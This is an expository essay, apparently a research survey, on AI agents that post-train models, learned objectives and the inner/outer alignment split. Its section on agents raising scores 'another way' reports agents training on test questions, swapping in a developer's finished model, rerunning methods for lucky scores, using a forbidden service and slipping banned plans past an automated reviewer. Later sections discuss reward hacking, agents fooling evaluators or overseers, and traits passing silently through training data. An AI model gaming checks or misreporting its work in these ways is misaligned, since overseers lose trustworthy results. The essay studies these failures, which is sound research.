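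In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at writing Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. Claude found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove copies of the test problems and started training on 203,178 examples, but the training run timed out after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples. The resulting model scored 28.7%, and a final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62.

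Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 23.2% across all models and tests, with harder tests given more weight. The base models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. However, the base models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On narrow targets, the agents sometimes did better than the developers. One agent trained a model to score 89% on calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for the official version, which also had to be good at many other things.

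Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Meta-Train, a system that repeatedly proposes a training method, runs it and evaluates the result. But the agents in Rank and colleagues' runs chose methods conservatively. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and spent their effort on the data and settings. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a similar finding, that agents repair their code and rerun training but rarely revise their first strategy. Its approach is to fine-tune agents on records of earlier training experiments, so the agent that designs the training has itself been trained to do so.

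### Research with a score to raise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), of Anthropic and UC Berkeley, built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and let them choose their own research ideas. The agents had to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, described each method in a short paper before testing it, and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

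Three to five tests measured each problem. For each test, the score was

share of gap closed = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

so going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying n numbers together and taking the nth root. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't make up for failing one test by doing very well on another. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

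For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a further test that the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent-made method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check for side effects and scored above zero, partly because the geometric mean is a strict measure.

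In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score in that same audit, and the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data.

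### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities of language models and one about detecting when data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of language-model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

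They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave them up quickly and presented weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

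Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found much the same weaknesses. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they point out. The team plans to test newer models.

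The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain the contrast. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents received a reliable score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether a direction was promising. The software, time limits and standards of success also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

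The companies that develop these agents also publish their own measures. As Kirgis and colleagues report, Anthropic has pointed to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Both claims are self-reported, and neither measures who directs the research, because an agent can succeed at coding sessions or save weeks of work while a person makes all the important decisions.

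### How an agent differs from a learned optimizer

When an agent post-trains a model, gradient descent, the simple algorithm that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, still updates the parameters. But the agent chooses the data, the loss, the length of training and which version to keep, and these choices shape the result as much as the update formula does.

VeLO can't take on a new objective without further meta-training. A post-training agent receives its objective in words, so it can work towards better mathematics in one run and better medical answers in the next without any change to its weights. The agent can also misunderstand or refuse the task, neither of which makes sense for an update rule that takes in gradients.

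The agent also uses knowledge about the system it trains. When the 4-billion-parameter model in the Python example failed to load, Opus 4.5 worked out that the model was also built to handle images and needed a missing configuration file. Chen and colleagues' agents ranked several methods before each attempt and wrote down the reasons for their choice. The agents thus compared plans explicitly, though their written reasons may not fully match the computation that produced the choice.

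The agents also do reasonably well on Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. Opus 4.5 changed its plan when training took too long. On two of the ten problems, Chen and colleagues' agents switched to another training method once it was working better than the one they were using. None of these experiments deliberately reversed the effects of an agent's actions, so the evidence is informal. Kirgis and colleagues' agents adapted well to broken software and badly to a failing research direction, which suggests they are agents with poor judgement about research. The language model inside AlphaEvolve is a weaker example of an agent, because it answers one request at a time and does not choose which programs are kept.

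If the base optimizer includes everything that decides how a system is trained, then it includes the task pursuit of an AI agent that designs the training. We can then no longer call the process goalless, and the agent's own goals or other traits might end up in the system it trains.

### When agents raise the score another way

Rank and colleagues told their agents not to train on test questions and not to submit a different model from the one provided. Some agents broke these rules. One trained repeatedly on all 448 questions of a science test. Another failed several times to fine-tune its model and then submitted a finished assistant from the model's original developer. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, also broke the rules most often, in 12 of 84 runs according to an automated judge. Runs with a detected violation received only the base model's score.

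It isn't always clear whether an agent meant to cheat. One test's questions were in a file labelled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used the file. In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with a certain paid service, but used that service about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could read.

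Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. If a method's true score is 20 and random variation has a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten tries will average about 23, even though the method hasn't improved. In other cases, agents imitated a test's format in their training data or tried to get a prohibited plan past the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating attempts. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted.

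A learned optimizer can also score well in a way that nobody intended, but unlike these agents, it has no instructions to break. The agents could often restate theirs. Their failures also affect the trained system directly, because the agent shapes the model around what it pursued instead of what people had asked for. A model that has memorised the science test, for example, may have learned very little science.

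### Passing on traits through numbers

An agent could also pass on traits unrelated to its task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. In their best-known example, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, compared with 12% before training. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

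A model with two parameters shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on a + b, its fondness for owls depends on b, and both parameters start at 0. Someone trains the teacher to like owls, which raises b to 1, so a + b is now 1 as well. The student also starts from 0 and learns only to match the teacher's numbers, with the loss

L = (a + b − 1)² / 2

The slope is the same for a and b, so gradient descent raises both equally until each is 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now half as strong as the teacher's, although its training data contained nothing about owls. In a model where the numbers depended on a + c instead, the same training would leave b at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the two models start with the same parameters, one small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher.

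Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here α is a scaling factor, and B and A are narrow matrices whose width r is called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

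Nief and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model as teacher and student, and told the teacher to love wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on the teacher's numbers, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. At rank 32, the figure was only 12.9% when the standard opening instructions used in training were removed.

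This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. They couldn't examine the strongest of the earlier results, which came from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The effect requires LoRA, but that isn't very reassuring because agents often choose LoRA. In Rank and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.3 Codex used it in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning about two-thirds of the time.

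An agent that writes training data for a copy of itself, or for another model with the same starting weights, would come closest to the conditions for subliminal learning. Chen and colleagues' main experiments largely avoided those conditions. Their rules banned training data copied from the agent or from any stronger model, and 74% of the methods used text that the target model had generated itself. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, the agent created the data from simple templates and public datasets. The audit covered only the ten known problems, so it couldn't show whether Opus 4.8 picked up anything else. Subliminal learning shows that traits can pass between models through training data, but none of this is direct evidence that a research agent has passed on its own goals.

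### Is the agent just a tool?

One could object that people still run the process, because they set the objective and decide which results to use, and the agent only does the work in between.

| | Decided by people | Decided by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Training games, score, selection procedure, final simplification | Edits to the code |
| Rank and colleagues | Base model, test, time limit, rules | Data, training method, settings, version to submit |
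| Chen and colleagues | Problems, tests, banned methods, budget | Research ideas, training methods, next experiment |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question, budget, final verdict | Hypotheses, experiments, conclusions |

People also contribute knowledge in the middle of the process. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages people's experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as reusable skills for an agent. Agents with these skills did better on PostTrainBench than agents with only a command line. Chen and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

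The objection is right about who has authority, but the process can still have goals. An employee whose manager sets the targets and checks the results still has goals and makes decisions. Two models can also do equally well on ten tests and behave differently everywhere else, and the agent's choices determine which one gets made. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents didn't need people's ideas as a starting point. Thirty runs in which the agents chose their own direction did about as well as thirty that began with a researcher's idea, though only on problems that already had good tests.

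Human selection also works only as well as people can judge the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on AI safety could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Such errors could go unnoticed because important parts of the work have no clear test and are hard to supervise. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could see what was wrong with the agents' papers partly because they had spent months on the same questions. No reviewer will have that background when an agent works on a question that no person has studied closely.

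## Does the split between base objective and mesa-objective survive?

When a trained system pursues the wrong thing, AI safety researchers usually ask whether the failure was in outer alignment or inner alignment, terms introduced by Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment means making the base objective agree with what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. A system is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

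In the maze with red doors, the programmers want the agent to reach doors and reward it for reaching them, so outer alignment holds. If the agent then runs to red things instead of doors in a new maze, inner alignment has failed.

This picture assumes that programmers write the base objective and training finds the mesa-objective. Learned rewards and DiscoRL's learned targets fit neither description. Nobody wrote them, but training uses them to adjust the policy.

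### A third gap

With an outer loop, programmers write a meta-objective instead. The outer loop finds a base objective that does well by it, and training on that base objective produces a policy, which may have a goal of its own:

intention → meta-objective → learned base objective → policy's own goal

Each arrow is a gap, so there are now three gaps. Not every learned update rule adds one. VeLO, for example, changes only how a model's parameters are updated, and the loss is still one that people wrote and anyone can read. A learned reward does add a gap, because it replaces the criterion that people wrote.

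Suppose an outer loop designs a reward for agents in mazes, and its meta-objective is the number of doors the trained agents reach. Every door in meta-training is red, so rewarding agents for touching red things works as well as rewarding them for reaching doors. The outer loop happens to settle on the reward for touching red things. Someone then freezes this reward and uses it to train a new agent in a building with blue doors and red vases. The agent learns to run to the vases, because it is rewarded for touching them and not for reaching the doors.

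A different training history can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the doors in meta-training have many colours, and the outer loop finds a reward for reaching doors. The new agent happens to train in mazes with only red doors and learns to look for red. In the building with blue doors, it runs to a red vase.

| | Fault in the learned reward | Fault in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Doors in meta-training | all red | many colours |
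| The learned reward pays for | red things | doors |
| Mazes in which the agent trains | blue doors, red vases | red doors |
| Given a blue door and a red vase, the agent goes to | the vase | the vase |

These agents behave the same in the final test, but they need different repairs. One needs a new reward, and more training with the old reward would only strengthen its habit. The other has a good reward and needs more varied mazes.

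More gaps between objectives don't always mean more failures, because gaps can cancel out and some are deliberate. An agent trained among red doors and rewarded for reaching red ones might learn to seek the doors' shape instead of their colour. It would then walk to blue doors, as intended, even though its goal differs from its base objective, which in turn differs from the meta-objective. The gap between fitness and the best reward for Singh and colleagues' simulated bird is deliberate.

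### Base and mesa as relative roles

One way to keep the old terms is to use them like "parent" and "child", so that the same system can be both. In Drexler's chain of AI services, for example, a service in the middle can be a meta-optimizer for the one below it and a mesa-optimizer for the one above. Hubinger and colleagues add that the base optimizer of the final service could be either the service just before it or the whole chain leading up to it. Even in 2019, then, where the base optimizer began was partly a matter of choice.

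On this reading, the fault in the learned reward is an inner failure of the outer loop, which selected for reaching doors but produced a reward that favours red. It is also an outer failure of the agent's training, because the agent does what it was rewarded for and the reward was wrong. Both descriptions are correct, and using both is fine as long as people say which pair of levels they mean. Otherwise, an engineer can't tell from "inner alignment failure" whether to replace the reward or the mazes.

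The 2019 paper also has no term for the upper gap, a mismatch between what an outer loop selects for and what the selected reward function rewards. A network that turns "touched a red vase" into the number 1 doesn't search for anything, so by the paper's definition it has no mesa-objective. One could treat the reward network and the training it drives as a single optimizer, but the designers intended to produce that optimizer, so it would count as meta-optimization, which the paper sets aside.

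The roles can also extend upwards. When Hubinger later revised his definitions, a commenter suggested treating the human designer as the base optimizer of the whole system, which gives three levels even in ordinary training. Hubinger agreed that this view was valid but didn't find it helpful to think of a model as a subagent of gradient descent, because gradient descent isn't trying to do anything. The commenter answered that the scheme should also cover optimizers that are more like agents. This argument is stronger now that AI agents choose the data and methods for post-training.

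### A chain of objectives

Another option is to replace the pair with numbered levels: O₀ for the intention, O₁ for the meta-objective, O₂ for the learned base objective and O₃ for the policy's goal. The fault in the reward is then a mismatch between O₁ and O₂, and the fault in the policy is a mismatch between O₂ and O₃. Each further learned level adds another possible mismatch.

The numbering removes the ambiguity, but it makes the objectives look more alike than they are. The meta-objective scores rewards by how well agents trained with them do. The learned reward scores what one agent does at each step. The policy's goal, if it has one, ranks outcomes that the agent could bring about. The researcher Paul Christiano noticed this problem in the ordinary two-step picture. In an interview quoted in Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*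 (2022), he says that the outer objective ranks systems, and one then hopes the system will adopt the same objective for itself. He admits that this equivocates, and with a learned base objective the equivocation happens twice.

Neighbouring objectives therefore don't have to be identical. The best reward function for Singh and colleagues' bird rewarded variety far more than eating. A bird that maximised it perfectly would put variety far ahead of worms, but the actual bird, with its limited model of the world, ate more worms with it than with any other reward function. Whether O₂ is a good choice depends on the learner as well as on O₁.

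The chain is a good list of places to look first, but it leaves out some influences on a policy, such as the population-based training that led Krueger and colleagues' agents to cooperate.

### Going by behaviour

Hubinger's later definitions rely much less on what is inside the system. An agent is "impact aligned" if it doesn't do things that people would judge bad or catastrophic. Its behavioural objective is the objective a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour, and it is "intent aligned" if the best possible policy for that objective would be impact aligned. For intent alignment to lead to impact alignment, the agent also needs "capability robustness", meaning it still performs well on its behavioural objective in new situations.

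Intent alignment can come from outer alignment and "objective robustness" together. The base objective is outer aligned if any model that performed perfectly on it would be intent aligned. The agent has objective robustness if its behavioural objective agrees with the base objective. Inner alignment is then one way to get objective robustness, and it applies only to models that contain a search.

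This suits learned update rules, since nobody knows whether rules like VeLO contain a search. It also makes the two maze agents easy to classify, because both run to vases and so neither is intent aligned. But the explanation of each failure still depends on the base objective. The agent with the faulty reward counts as objective robust, because it does what is rewarded, but its reward isn't outer aligned. The agent that trained among red doors isn't objective robust, though its reward is outer aligned. The behavioural definitions therefore need a base objective but not a mesa-objective, and in these systems the base objective is the harder one to identify.

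Outer alignment also becomes harder to apply. Hubinger accepted that the concept starts to break down when a reward function isn't well defined over the whole world. A learned reward returns a number for any input, but nobody chose the numbers it returns for inputs outside its meta-training. Outer alignment concerns what a perfect maximiser of the reward would do, which depends mostly on those inputs.

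Readers found problems with the behavioural objective too. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so it isn't clear what a perfect observer would infer. An agent seen only among red doors could be seeking doors or red things. One critic imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who causes a catastrophe by building a dangerous system by mistake. The researcher's objective is fine, but it seems odd to blame the catastrophe on a lack of capability robustness. Another reader doubted there is a clear line between pursuing a goal badly and pursuing a different one.

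*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* proposes defining intent alignment in terms of the mesa-objective instead. This gives "intent" something definite to refer to. But the definition brings back the need to find an objective inside the system, and it can't classify a system that has none.

Behaviour is the right basis for deciding whether a system is safe to use, but behavioural terms are less helpful for repairing it.

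### Turner's objections

Turner argues that the split itself is a mistake. He starts from the claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an agent's computations and needn't become what the agent wants. In an example much like the maze, an agent gets a reward only at the goal, which is also the only red object. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so it doesn't show that the resulting agent will want reward. Turner limits the essay to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world.

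The extended maze supports part of this. When the only objects in training are red doors, a reward for red and a reward for doors give the same number at every step, so they produce exactly the same agent. The reward each would have given for a vase has no effect on the agent. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether the reward was outer aligned even if their agents were identical.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues against the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want so well that a very capable system could safely maximise it, and then making the system care about nothing else. Turner thinks both steps are harder than they need to be.

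Suppose the objective is an evaluation of how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that cares only about this evaluation doesn't care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind will always contain errors to exploit. He suggests thinking of the loss as a chisel that shapes the agent and doesn't have to match the goal the trainer wants it to have. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Turner adds that human values didn't come from people adopting a perfect internal reward as their goal. A plan that requires the agent's goal to match the loss exactly therefore rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

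In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger had already called it "our biggest mistake" that the terms presume one particular way to build an aligned model, which is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes for it. He also gave Turner a looser definition, in which the aim is a model with the goal that the reward describes. For example, an overseer might watch an agent through a window and press a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. A fake display could fool the overseer, but that wouldn't matter if the agent had come to want gold coins. Turner objects less to this version. Hubinger still thinks that fooling the overseer is a practical worry, and that the overseer would need more data to rule out an agent that also wants silver coins.

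A commenter on the essay agreed that a loss shapes a system without defining its goal but argued, contrary to Turner, that this makes the problem harder, because designers who can't choose a system's goal by writing it down have even less control over the result. This seems partly right. Turner's view removes the need for a flawless objective, but someone still has to predict what a given series of updates will produce, and Turner calls that the bottleneck. He also accepts that it is sometimes fine to reward the outcome one wants, as when training a chess program to win.

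Whether trained systems come to seek reward is partly an empirical question, which Turner revisited in December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models often take shortcuts, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program. He argues that this is gaming the task, which is different from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials by Turner's count. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A reply to the essay points out that a model trying to "solve the task" may be following something closer to the reward than to what people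 meant, which could be dangerous for similar reasons.

DiscoRL already uses its targets as a tool for shaping agents. The outer loop evaluates the meta-network by how well its agents play, so the targets don't have to describe good play. It makes little sense to require that a learned base objective be safe to maximise, when even the bird's best reward would not be. But the problem of writing a good objective then moves to the meta-objective, because the outer loop searches for whatever scores well on it, even if no agent in the system wants anything.

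### Finding the faulty level

If someone wrote the maze reward by hand, an engineer could see in the code that a vase gives no reward. With a learned reward, the engineer has to run the network or interpret its weights to find out whether a vase gives any reward.

The easiest test is to show the reward network a red door, a blue door, a red vase and a blue vase. If it rewards both red objects and neither blue one, it is rewarding colour. Testing a rule like Disco103 is much harder because its targets depend on a stretch of play and on the rule's memory, so four examples would settle very little. Hubinger and colleagues point to a proposal by Amin and Singh for choosing test environments one at a time, so that each new one helps distinguish between the goals that are still possible.

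Another test is to replace one level and keep the rest. An engineer could train a new agent in the same mazes as the original, but with a hand-written reward for reaching doors, and judge it by the same meta-objective. If the learned reward was at fault, the new agent should reach doors. If the policy was at fault, the new agent will probably run to vases as the original did, because both rewards give the same score when the doors are red.

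A third test is to carry on training the original agent in the building with blue doors and red vases. Let p be its probability of choosing the vase, and s the number that determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With a learning rate of 1, a gradient step on the average reward is

new s = s + p × (1 − p) × (reward for vase − reward for door)

Suppose p starts at 0.9. If the learned reward is 1 for doors and 0 for vases, p falls below 0.5 after 14 steps and below 0.1 after 27. If the reward is for red, p rises to about 0.97 after 27 steps.

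| Test | Fault in the learned reward | Fault in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Show the reward network a red vase | it pays | it doesn't pay |
| Train a new agent in the same mazes with a hand-written reward for doors | goes to the door | probably still goes to the vase |
| Carry on training the old agent among blue doors and red vases | goes to the vase more often | goes to the vase less often |

In the last test, an agent with a very strong habit may fail to improve even if the reward is correct. Starting from p = 0.9999, the correct reward would take about 10,000 steps to bring p down to 0.5, because the agent almost never tries the door. Turner has a similar example of someone who likes sweets and has sworn off dentists, and so never experiences whatever reward a visit might bring.

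Researchers already use swaps of this kind for other purposes. Gaspard compared agents trained with random and discovered meta-network weights, and Luo gave new agents the memory from another agent's training. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a different outer loop to find out why their agents cooperated. Researchers could use the same method to look for a wrong goal. Swapping the meta-objective takes the most compute, because the whole outer loop has to run again. Comparing two existing rules, such as VeLO and Celo2, takes less compute but is less informative, because they differ in more than their meta-objectives.

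Fixing an agent's behaviour by replacing one part doesn't always show that the part was faulty. The designer of Sorg and colleagues' bird wanted it to eat worms and rewarded it for exactly that, yet replacing the reward fixed its behaviour. Improving the bird might have worked too, since it didn't need a substitute reward once it could see the worm and plan far enough ahead. An engineer who tried only new rewards, or only better planners, would blame whichever part they had replaced. Testing each reward with each planner would show that the problem is in the combination, and the engineer could then make whichever change is easier.
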